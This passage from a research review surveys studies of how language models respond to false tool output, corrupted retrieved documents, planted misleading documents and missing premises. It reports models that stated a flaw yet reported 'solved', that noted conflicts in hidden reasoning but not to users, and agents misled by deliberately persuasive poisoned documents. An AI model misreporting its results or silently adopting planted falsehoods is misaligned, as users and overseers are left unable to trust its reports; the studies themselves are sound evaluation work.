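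This formula has the same form as Kawada and Kellis's, with 1 − λ as the prior weight, but it makes a stronger assumption. It averages the two sources, so giving the tool more weight means giving prior knowledge less. An ideal Bayesian would instead multiply the odds from independent sources. Prior odds of 9 to 1 and independent support of 3 to 1 would give 27 to 1, or 96%, so even weak evidence for the right answer would help. The theorem therefore applies to reasoners that average. Real models seem to average in part, since tools had both a larger push and a lower prior weight than users in all nine models that Kawada and Kellis measured.

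Zhao and colleagues tested their account on questions that models answered with and without Python and Wikipedia. They estimated in which cases the initial support for the right answer exceeded the tool's support. In those cases, tool use turned 15.2% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's answers from right to wrong, compared with 0.5% in the others.

Much of that difference is unsurprising, because a model can only lose a right answer that it already has. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the changes in log-odds among the questions. After shuffling, the probability of the right answer fell from above 50% to below it in 6.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% in the actual data. A stricter shuffle, within groups of similar questions, gave 10.2%, which would account for about two-thirds of the losses but leave a substantial remainder. Across both groups, weighted by size, tools still raised the average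 probability of the right answer by about 17 points.

Even correct tool output can lead a model to a wrong answer. On a question about the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85, the model initially gave 99% to the correct option, which combined the number 98,770 with an equivalent formula. Python confirmed both, but the model then switched to an option that listed only the number, again with 99% confidence. The model usually remains confident in such failures. Among wrong answers where the evidence was irrelevant or contradicted the answer, 98.2% still had a probability of at least 80%.

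In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues took cases where a model had been confident and right until using a tool led it to a wrong answer. They extracted one misleading clue from each case and presented it in four ways, with no tool running. On average across three models, the clue overturned 69% of the answers when the prompt framed it as part of the model's own reflection, 50% when framed as tool output, 44% when given as plain context, and 19% when a warning limited the tool's authority. Because the cases were chosen for having gone wrong, these rates show the effect of framing but don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

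### Why earlier studies disagreed

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) addresses a discrepancy between two earlier studies of how models respond when a passage contradicts their training. It reports that Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues later found that models followed the contradicting text about 96% of the time. The paper attributes this gap to the quality of the texts, since swapping a name into an existing passage leaves clues that something is wrong, while writing a new passage does not.

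It argues that other disagreements arose because researchers had compared three different situations. A model may be given a document alone, be given it after committing to an answer, or be told which source to use. Jeripity Venkata tested five models in all three situations with factual questions, such as who directed a film, each paired with one confident false sentence. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

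| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When the instruction was to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time.

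Whether a fact was famous or obscure mattered most after a model had committed to an answer. At that point, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 95% of obscure facts and 71% of famous ones. The high rates overstate the damage, because the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without any document and so had no correct answer to lose on the rest.

The evidence for the three-way division is uneven. The instruction has a very large effect that is hard to dispute. The claim about text quality relies on comparisons between other people's studies, because all the false sentences in these experiments had the same confident style. Llama also resisted famous falsehoods when given only the sentence, although the framework predicts that fame should matter little in that case.

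### Where the accounts agree and what they leave open

In all three accounts, as in *ClashEval* before them, the effect of a false statement depends on how strongly the model already favours an answer to that question. Jeripity Venkata found that strong prior knowledge protects a model, while Zhao and colleagues found that harm concentrates where prior knowledge is strong. These findings can both be true because a confident model changes its answer less often, but when it does, it is more likely to be giving up a right answer.

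None of the accounts explains why models differ so much. The prior weight and the push in Kawada and Kellis's formula have to be measured in each subject, because neither a model's size nor its results in another subject determine them. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, had a prior weight of 0.64 in arithmetic and 0.17 in logic puzzles. Zhao and colleagues' threshold depends on how much support the right answer has, which nobody knows in practice. Their substitute compares how settled the model's answers are with and without tools, much like the correction in *ClashEval*. Jeripity Venkata's framework identifies the main influence in each situation but gives no formula for its strength.

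The wording of a question can change whether a model repeats a false statement or gives the true answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open-weight models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. With an ordinary question, Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital. With the same false statement but a prompt ending "Of course, the capital of [country] is", it gave the true capital 95% of the time. A prior weight measured with one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another. The study used raw text without the usual chat format and allowed only very short answers, so chatbots in normal use may be less sensitive to wording.

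Further training to follow instructions did not have a consistent effect either. It made Ministral models rely more on memory and Qwen3 models less. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of answers that followed the falsehood rose from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model but fell by up to 39 percentage points in some newer models.

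## How accuracy falls as retrieved documents become wrong

In most experiments on conflicting claims, researchers show a model one false statement at a time. In everyday use, a search program often chooses what the model reads and may return several documents, some right and some wrong. If a tenth of a clinic's reference documents contain mistakes, its AI assistant's accuracy might fall by a tenth, or by much less or much more.

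### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval-augmented generation means looking up documents and placing them in a model's context before it answers. A typical system works in five steps:

1. A program cuts the documents into short passages, often of about 100 words.
2. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
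3. When a user asks a question, the program turns it into an embedding too and finds the few passages that are closest to it.
4. The program pastes those passages into the prompt along with the question.
5. The language model writes an answer.

An answer can be lost at any of these steps, even if every document is correct. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) followed 500 questions through such a system. With the shortest passages, 23 questions became unanswerable before any search began, mostly because the program split the relevant text or discarded short leftover pieces. The program found the right source for 73% of questions when it retrieved two passages and for 83% when it retrieved five. But the answers were best with three passages and clearly worse with five. One possible reason is that the program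 cut off long prompts, and the question came after the passages.

### Four kinds of corrupted document

In *RAGStress*, Yang and colleagues varied the kind of error and its severity separately. They started from 14,042 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a standard test that covers 57 academic subjects. For each question they produced a short reference article that states the right answer. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, then wrote twelve corrupted versions of each article, with four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity (subtle, moderate and obvious):

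- Factual corruption names a wrong option as the correct answer.
- Contradiction keeps the right answer but adds a claim that another option is correct.
- A numeric typo changes a figure in the right answer, for example from 100 to 10, but leaves its letter (A, B, C or D) unchanged.
- Off-topic filler adds two or three irrelevant sentences and leaves the answer alone.

Five models each answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, giving 52,500 answers. In most conditions, the program searched only one kind of article at one severity and gave the model the five closest matches. Each of these collections held one article per question, so at most one of the five matches belonged to the question being asked. The prompt did not warn the models about errors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severities.

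| Documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Off-topic filler | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
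| All versions mixed | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

With clean articles, all five models scored close to 100%, so these scores did not show the large differences between them. With factual corruption, all five scored lower than they did without documents. A model's accuracy without documents poorly predicted its accuracy with factual corruption. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Opus 4.6 without documents, but with factual corruption it scored 30% and Opus scored 75%.

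These figures allow a rough estimate of how many bad documents a system can afford. Suppose a share q of questions retrieves a factually corrupted article and the rest retrieve a clean one. Accuracy then falls in a straight line:

accuracy = clean score − q × (clean score − corrupted score).

With q at 10%, Opus would score about 97%, Qwen 93% and Llama 91%. A model would score higher without the documents once q passes about 24% for Qwen, 27% for Sonnet, 46% for DeepSeek, 79% for Llama and 84% for Opus. Llama's threshold is high because it answers so few questions correctly without documents, and Opus's is high because it often rejects wrong ones. The thresholds would be lower in real systems, since real documents rarely state the answer to a user's question so directly.

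The severity of factual corruption made almost no difference to accuracy. Sonnet scored 51%, 53% and 52% with subtle, moderate and obvious corruption, and no model's scores varied by more than about three points. With contradictions, all five models did worst at the moderate level, where Sonnet scored 41% against 56% at the other two, although for Opus the difference was less than two points. *ClashEval*, by contrast, found that models follow a false figure less often the more implausible it is. The two results may be compatible, because every wrong answer in *RAGStress* was one of the exam's four options. Exam writers usually try to make those plausible, so even the "obvious" errors were probably much less absurd than a tenfold overdose. A language model also assigned the severity labels, and nobody checked whether people would agree with them.

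Numeric typos lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 10 percentage points, and filler lowered it by less than 5. Both tests are easier than they sound because they left the right answer in place. In the typo test, scoring counted only the answer's letter, which was unchanged, so a model could ignore the altered figure. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions whose answer is the figure itself, such as a drug dose.

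When the program searched all the versions together, about 79% of the passages it retrieved were corrupted. Opus still scored 95% and Llama 75%, far above their scores with factual corruption alone. But of the four kinds of corruption, only factual corruption removes the right answer. If the four kinds were equally common among the corrupted passages, about 60% of all retrieved passages supported only the right answer, 20% supported only a wrong one, and 20% supported both. A model could then have found most of the right answers just by following the majority.

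### Counting the altered passages

*RAGStress* didn't vary how many of the five passages were wrong, but *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) did, in a smaller test with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that ran on an ordinary laptop processor. The program retrieved three passages for each question, and simple rules then altered some of them by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a "not". Fasolino prompted the model to answer only from the passages and to reply "Not enough information" if it couldn't.

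| Passages altered | Right answers lost | 95% interval | Answers that contained a planted falsehood | Answers that declined to commit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0–1.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 25.0–47.6% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 40.1–66.5% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 51.5–92.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The second column covers only questions that the model answered correctly with unaltered passages. The first altered passage lowered accuracy about twice as much as each of the next two. If each altered passage independently had a 35.7% chance of spoiling an answer, two would spoil 59% of answers and three would spoil 73%, which is close to what Fasolino measured. But the intervals are wide enough to fit other curves, and the mix of questions differs between rows because a rule could alter a passage only if it found something to change.

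Many of the lost answers were refusals, which do less harm than false statements. But a refusal didn't mean the model had rejected the falsehood, since in 58% of the answers that contained a planted falsehood, the model also declined to commit.

The instruction to use only the passages probably made the losses in accuracy worse. The model answered 84% of the questions correctly when it had no passages and could use its own knowledge, compared with 78% when it had the unaltered passages. When given three true but irrelevant passages, it always replied that it lacked information, even on questions it could answer from memory. The instruction had largely stopped it from using its prior knowledge, which might otherwise have counteracted the altered text. If the standard is faithfulness to the premises, a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid because its passages do so has followed its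 instructions correctly.

These results replace an earlier version that Fasolino withdrew. A formula in the original program always altered at least one passage, so the baseline, which was meant to have no errors, contained one. Some of the model's baseline answers could only have come from altered text, including one that put the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany". A reviewer thought the gap between two conditions that should have been identical was too large to be chance, and asked for an investigation. Fasolino also withdrew a ranking of the three alteration rules because they had not made equal numbers of changes. When the program was set to alter all three passages, the number rule did so only 6% of the time.

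The corrected experiment has a proper baseline, but it covers only one small model and 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous people and places. The upward trend is convincing, although the exact percentages should not be applied to other systems.

### What the smooth curves consist of

Muthyam found a gentler decline when information was missing rather than false. Each retrieved passage had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced with a random, irrelevant one from the collection. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.55, 0.49 and 0.44 at the three levels. The answers came from FLAN-T5-base, a small, old model.

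The loss of passages that hold the answer accounts for nearly all of this decline. If one passage holds the answer, it survives 90% of the time at the lowest level and 70% at the highest, a relative fall of 22%. The share of questions for which the model received a passage from the right source fell by 21%, and the score fell by 19%. The average declined smoothly because more and more questions lost the one passage they needed, so we need not assume that each answer got slightly worse.

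False passages can produce a similar curve. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 fell steadily as the share of misleading passages rose. Both models abandoned correct answers more often when one passage in three was misleading, and they abandoned about 57% of them when every passage was. Their confidence in wrong answers also rose, so a user would have had less warning of errors when the documents were worst.

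A collection of documents can be slightly wrong because a few documents contain errors or because many contain small ones. In these experiments, accuracy falls gradually as the number of false documents grows, but it depends very little on how wrong each one is, provided the error is plausible. Correcting half of the false documents should therefore help much more than making every false document half as wrong.

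That holds for the share of answers that are wrong, but when a model copies a figure such as a dose from a document, a smaller error in the document still means a smaller error in the answer. Multiple-choice tests can't measure this difference in error size.

### When other documents protect an answer

Correct documents can keep a model from repeating an error in a false one. Suppose three documents each have a 10% chance of being wrong, independently, and the model follows the majority. Even if all the wrong documents agree, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the second and third documents are copies of the first, the risk stays at 10%.

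Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, compared copies with independently written documents. They used questions about invented events, which no model could have learned about in training, and included only documents from which GPT-4o could find the answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 73% of the questions correctly with one document and 72% with either five identical copies or five paraphrases. With five documents from different genres, such as news, blogs and an encyclopedia, it answered 88% correctly. Across the four models tested, five varied documents raised accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points. All the documents were accurate, so the results show that variety protects against a model misreading a text, but not whether it protects against a false text.

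Copies have a much stronger effect when documents disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or product and asked which value was right. Most models preferred a table attributed to a government agency over one attributed to a social media user. Showing the social media table twice shifted the models' preferences by 34 points on average when the copies named different users, and by 30 when both named the same user. When a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points. The effect therefore came mainly from repeating the text, and the number of people behind it hardly mattered.

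This seems to conflict with Kawada and Kellis's finding that exact repeats of a value add almost nothing. But in their tests the repeated value competed with the model's own knowledge, whereas here it competed with another document. The practical danger for a retrieval system is an error that many websites have copied from one source, because the search program may return five versions of it and one independent correction. Removing duplicates helps only if the program can recognise a rewritten copy.

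Redundancy can also fail when the truth is harder to extract than the falsehood. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, programs in which a language model runs its own series of searches. In one task the agent had to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records led to the right supplier, but no document named it as the answer. The researchers then added one short trade review that named the wrong supplier.

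Across 100 tasks of this kind, adding one false document lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 82% to 16%, Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96% to 26% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 89% to 1%. GPT-5.4 found at least one true record every time, but with the false document present it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45.

Further tests with GPT-5.4 suggest that it could usually work out the answer once it had all the evidence. When the researchers gave it every record at once along with the false document, it solved 91 of the 100 tasks. When they replaced one chain with a report that stated the true answer directly, it solved 63, compared with 12 in the baseline run. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the baseline score only to 28. If a solver had been given the same records and the false document as premises, a consistency check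 would have exposed the contradiction.

### One document or several

One false document can mislead research agents almost as often as several do. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) created documents that supported a particular false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, then let agents search a collection that included some of them. They tested six combinations of agent program and language model. Without these documents, none of the reports reached the false conclusion. With one document, 55% did, and with two to five, the share stayed between 58% and 61%.

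Google's Gemini Deep Research, by contrast, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, after which the share levelled off. For this test, Zhu and colleagues had to upload the documents directly instead of leaving them for the agent to find.

The timing of an error mattered much more than the number of copies. In the six combinations, agents adopted the false conclusion in 41% of reports when they saw the documents before starting their research, and in 86% when they saw them just before writing the report. An early error leaves time for other evidence to displace it. The documents were deliberately persuasive, and most imitated academic papers from respected institutions, so ordinary mistakes on the web may do less damage.

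### Are newer models more robust?

Newer models often resist false documents better, though the improvement is uneven. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) tested two older OpenAI models on questions they could mostly answer from memory. False documents cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 93% to 9% and GPT-4o mini's from 96% to 71%. When a program first converted the same documents into a graph of entities and relationships, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell further, to between 0% and 35% depending on the prompt.

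*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reports that newer models still adopted the document's answer in most conflicts on all but one of its datasets. GPT and Claude models relied on their own knowledge most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models.

Newer GPT models aren't always better at resisting misleading documents. In *DenialRAG* (2026), a single document written to mislead succeeded 52% of the time against GPT-4o, 69% against GPT-5.2 and 40% against GPT-5.5.

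GPT-5.5's results in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) also varied widely between subjects. Without documents, it answered at least 92% of questions correctly in every subject. Outdated documents misled it on 74 of 83 medical questions, but on only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 15 in policy and 2 of 18 in programming. The policy and programming samples are very small, but the gap between medicine and law is too large to attribute to chance.

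## Whether models notice and report false or missing premises

Most of the experiments with retrieved documents counted only right and wrong answers, so they don't show how often a model warned its user about a problem. A warning can make a wrong answer much less harmful.

Suppose a nurse asks a model for a 50-word leaflet explaining that amoxicillin, as a macrolide, is safe for people with a penicillin allergy. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so those people must not take it. The model can respond in four ways.

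| Response | What the nurse receives | Does she learn of the mistake? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the premise | A note that amoxicillin is a penicillin | Yes |
| Ask or abstain | A question about which drug she means, or a refusal | Usually, if the model gives a reason |
| Answer around the error silently | A leaflet about a real macrolide, with no comment | No |
| Adopt the error | The leaflet she asked for | No |

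A test that checked only the leaflet's accuracy would pass the third response, but the nurse would still believe that amoxicillin is a macrolide and might later act on that belief.

### False premises inside routine tasks

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested whether models that correct a false premise when it is presented alone still correct it when it is part of a task. They used 300 false premises, such as the one in a request to summarise Einstein's Nobel Prize speech about relativity (he won for the photoelectric effect). They presented each premise alone and then in up to ten task versions, which randomly combined background ("I'm a grad student"), a required format or length, and an instruction that discouraged extra comment, such as "no disclaimers needed".

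| Model | Corrected when alone | Corrected when alone and never adopted in a task | Adopted under one full task wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 10% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 15% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 14% | 58% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 68% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 80% | 4% |

GPT-5.1's fall from 96% to 10% is the paper's most striking result, but the measure is strict. A premise counts as lost if the model presents the falsehood as fact without warning in even one version of the task. A model with an independent 20% chance of doing this on each attempt would lose 89% of the premises over ten attempts.

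The last column comes from a separate test with a single wording that combined all the components, which is closer to what one user would experience. In this test, GPT-5.1 adopted 30% of the premises, compared with 0.7% when they appeared alone. That is still a large effect, but the ranking changes, with GPT-5.1 doing better than three of the other models.

How often models adopted false premises depended heavily on the wording of the task. Averaged over six models, background information alone raised the adoption rate by less than half a percentage point, a length limit by 9 points, and a mild instruction against extra comment by 10 points. In a further series of prompts, GPT-5.1 adopted 18% of the premises with a mild instruction against extra comment, 61% when the user wrote "no need to verify the basics", and 90% when the user asked it to state the claim as fact without caveats. The rate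 fell to 38% when the user told it to ignore safety guidelines and not question the premise, probably because such an openly manipulative request triggers the model's training to refuse.

Lack of space doesn't explain the missing corrections. Gemini adopted 29% of the premises with a 50-word limit and 40% with a 3,000-word limit, but only 15% with no limit.

Some of this behaviour comes from following instructions, because the users had discouraged unrequested comments. But "skip the intro" is not a request for false statements, and only the most strongly worded instructions ruled out a correction.

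### Evidence that the model still registers the error

Chen and colleagues argue that when a model has the knowledge to correct a false claim, it still notices the mistake even if it adopts the claim in a task. They took 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, corrected when each was presented alone but adopted in a task. They measured how improbable the words of each claim were to the model in both settings, and the two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.96. The model's internal states at those words were also nearly identical in the two settings.

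These measurements are inconclusive. Words can be improbable merely because they are rare, and a network tends to represent the same words similarly wherever they appear.

The researchers got better evidence by changing the model's internal states. They calculated the average difference between those states when the model corrected a premise and when it adopted one, then added this difference to a middle layer while the model worked on the task prompts. This raised corrections from none of the 134 premises to 58%. In a separate comparison, the calculated difference produced corrections in 50% of cases, while a random change to the same layer did so in only 10%. The added difference was the same for every premise and contained no facts about any of them, so the knowledge must have been available to the model during the task.

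This fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that models often use a value they would reject if asked to check it. The intervention isn't yet a practical remedy, because it lowered Qwen's accuracy on a general test from 78% to 61%. Adding an instruction to check facts didn't cause such a drop, but it produced corrections for only about 20% of the premises.

### Documents that contradict what a model knows

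*Choosing a Side is not Enough* measured how often models disclose a conflict between a supplied document and their own knowledge. It used questions that all five models answered reliably without help. Each model then received a document that supported a wrong answer, and it chose an answer and wrote a short justification.

Only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict. In every model, mentioning a conflict was correlated with keeping the right answer. This doesn't prove that mentioning it helps a model keep the right answer, because an implausible document would make both more likely.

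Plausibility did have a strong effect in a second experiment, where the models used the documents for realistic tasks such as drafting a leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Users are also least likely to catch plausible errors themselves.

Models that noticed a conflict didn't always report it or act on it. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning, which chat programs often hide, than in the justification. Gemini and Qwen also sometimes told the user about the conflict but still followed the document. Among the models that handled conflicts better, GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often.

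### Missing premises

If Ana's allergy record is missing, the model has no false statement to correct. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes three useful responses to missing information. The model can ask for the record, give a conditional answer (yes if she isn't allergic, no if she is) or decline to answer.

Two studies from 2025 suggested that training models to reason at length can make this problem worse. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote long, unproductive chains of thought about questions that lacked a premise, while other models were better at recognising that the premise was missing. Kirichenko and colleagues reported in AbstentionBench that reasoning training can make models less likely to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) explains that this benchmark covers six reasons why a question may be unanswerable, including missing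 context, false premises and outdated facts. It also includes answerable questions, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this finding. It compared reasoning models with versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining, relative to their ability to answer, even though they often identified missing information early in their chains of thought.

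*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether models detected that a question lacked necessary information and whether they abstained from answering it. Before any special training, the models tested abstained on only 19–41% of such questions. The researchers then trained a Qwen3 reasoning model by rewarding it for abstaining on them. After this training, the model detected the missing information in 78% of cases but abstained in only 64%, so it still gave an unsupported answer in nearly one in five of the cases where it had detected the problem.

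Their remedy trains the model to write whether the question is answerable before it starts to solve it, and to stop if it isn't. With this training, the model abstained almost every time it noticed a gap. The method helps less with gaps the model overlooks.

Ordinary accuracy scoring encourages models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention c, answering scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is greater than c. Accuracy scoring sets c at zero, so guessing is the better choice whenever the model has any chance of being right. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* instead describes a model trained with abstention rewards from 0.2 to 0.8, with a sentence in each prompt indicating the reward.

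Telling models that they may abstain can also help. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that models often notice in their reasoning that a premise is missing, but then invent an assumption to fill the gap and answer confidently. A two-sentence instruction allowing them to abstain changed this behaviour markedly, although it contained no information about the question. However, *Ask, Condition or Abstain* found that prompting alone didn't make models reliable.

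Models detect some types of flaw much more often than others. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave 11 models 4,623 flawed requests to recommend films, news, local businesses, products or books. For example, one user wanted a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the catalogue didn't list font sizes.

| Flaw in the request | Average share detected |
| --- | --- |
| It depends on information the system doesn't have | 77% |
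| It asks for something outside the system's permitted functions | 67% |
| It contradicts itself or the available data | 63% |
| It leaves out a necessary detail | 10% |

Across all types, the average was 51.5%, and the best model reached 60%. The 10% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because many people ask for recommendations in vague terms, and choosing one of several suitable films is often more helpful than asking another question. When an allergy record is missing, however, a model has no reasonable default to choose.

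When given 400 flawed requests and valid versions of the same requests, the models detected 49% of the flaws and wrongly objected to only 0.55% of the valid requests. They could probably question many more requests before the objections became a nuisance.

### Impossible engineering problems

*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version with one value or assumption changed to make it physically impossible. The models had to end each reply with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't mention that a problem might be flawed.

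One problem describes a beam on a bed that can push the beam up but can't hold it down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows it 2.84 mm lower than before. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Claude Haiku 4.5 used the impossible reading in its calculations.

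Three models, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected all 30 impossible problems. Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 each rejected between 23 and 28. In 11 of their 12 misses, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported "solved". An engineer reading the whole reply would see the correction, but a program reading only the status would miss it. Eight of the 12 misses involved the beam on its bed, where ignoring the gauge is a natural way to repair the problem, so this pattern may be less common in other problems.

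Skill at solving problems only partly predicted how often a model rejected impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate valid problems and rejected 28 of the impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only 7.

When Yang and Wang later retested several models under the original conditions, Opus 5 rejected only 12 of the 30, compared with 23, 26 and 29 in earlier runs. They couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its replies varied that much. They also tried replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. The table shows the results for the three models that completed the retest.

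| Model | Impossible problems rejected, "cannot solve" → "flawed" | Valid problems solved, "cannot solve" → "flawed" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 |

The new format led all three models to reject every impossible problem without being told to check for flaws. Opus 5 also solved more of the valid problems, but the other two models solved fewer. Sonnet 5.5 already rejected most of the impossible problems, so its losses on valid problems outweighed its gains.

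### Invented details in clinical questions

A question can also refer to something that doesn't exist. In a 2025 study, Omar, Sorin and Collins tested six models on 300 clinical cases, each containing one invented detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* cites a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50–82% of cases. A cautionary prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44% and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

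In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) examined how much harm such replies could do. They asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained an invented element, such as a non-existent bracket system listed among real ones. Only 50 of the 225 replies to these 45 questions contained any expression of doubt. This share ranged from 9% for Llama 3.3 to 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. A program searched the replies for 36 kinds of phrase that express doubt, so it may have missed some plain denials.

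About 27% of replies to questions with an invented element contained errors that could change a patient's treatment, compared with 2% of replies to the other questions. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules, under which only replies to questions with an invented element could count as describing a fabricated treatment protocol. A more informative comparison is among the questions with invented elements. The error rate was 25% when the invention was a passing detail and 29% when it was the subject of the question, so making the false premise more prominent did not reduce these errors.

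The kind of invention mattered much more. Inventions in questions about measurements and biomechanics led to potentially harmful replies 70% of the time. In questions about past cases and studies, where the inventions were mostly people, trials and citations, none of the replies were potentially harmful. Allaf and Ozcan chose the severity categories themselves, but the distinction is sensible because an untraceable citation wastes a clinician's time, while an invented protocol could change a patient's care.

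Users can't rely on an answer's tone to detect these errors. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small on-device language model that Apple offers app developers. It gave confident answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, while three other small models did so for 7–26%. The researchers also tested whether a classifier could tell the Apple model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones using 15 visible features, including length, hedging and stated confidence. The classifier scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

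Asking the same question several times worked much better. When a program withheld any answer on which the attempts disagreed, confidently invented answers fell from 75% to 3%. This probably works because the model invents something different each time. If the error is a widespread myth, the model might give the same wrong answer every time, and the program would not withhold it.

### What a formal reasoner can report

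A formal reasoner handles some of these flaws well. It can report that Ana's record is missing, unless it makes the closed-world assumption, and a consistency check can find two conflicting records. Lean also rejects undefined names, so it would stop at "serum neurostatin" instead of describing the test.

But these checks miss a false premise, such as "amoxicillin is a macrolide", if nothing else in the file contradicts it. A language model is more likely to recognise that mistake, but this helps the nurse only if the model reports it.

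The engineering problems show the same limit. Yang and Wang used two independent numerical solvers to confirm that each flawed problem was impossible. The solvers' perfect record partly reflects selection, because the researchers kept only problems on which both solvers agreed. The solvers could confirm that the gauge reading was bad because it contradicted the equations for the beam. If someone had recorded a load incorrectly but the value was still physically possible, the solvers would have calculated a wrong answer without warning. Someone also had to translate each problem into equations first.

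Formal reasoners and language models both do better when asked to check the premises. In *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models that read both text and images. The models identified 4–22% of flawed premises in mathematical questions without a prompt to check them, and 19–58% with one. A formal reasoner's consistency check gives a definite result if it runs to completion, but the best of these models missed about two in five flawed premises even when prompted.

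### When silent compliance is reasonable

Sometimes a user wants the model to adopt a false premise. A novelist may need a character to praise a product that doesn't exist, a teacher may want a paragraph with mistakes for students to find, and a lawyer may want to know what would follow from a disputed fact. A solver always accepts the premises it is given. A model that objected to every deliberate false premise would be tiresome, and users who write "no disclaimers needed" have already said they don't want comments.

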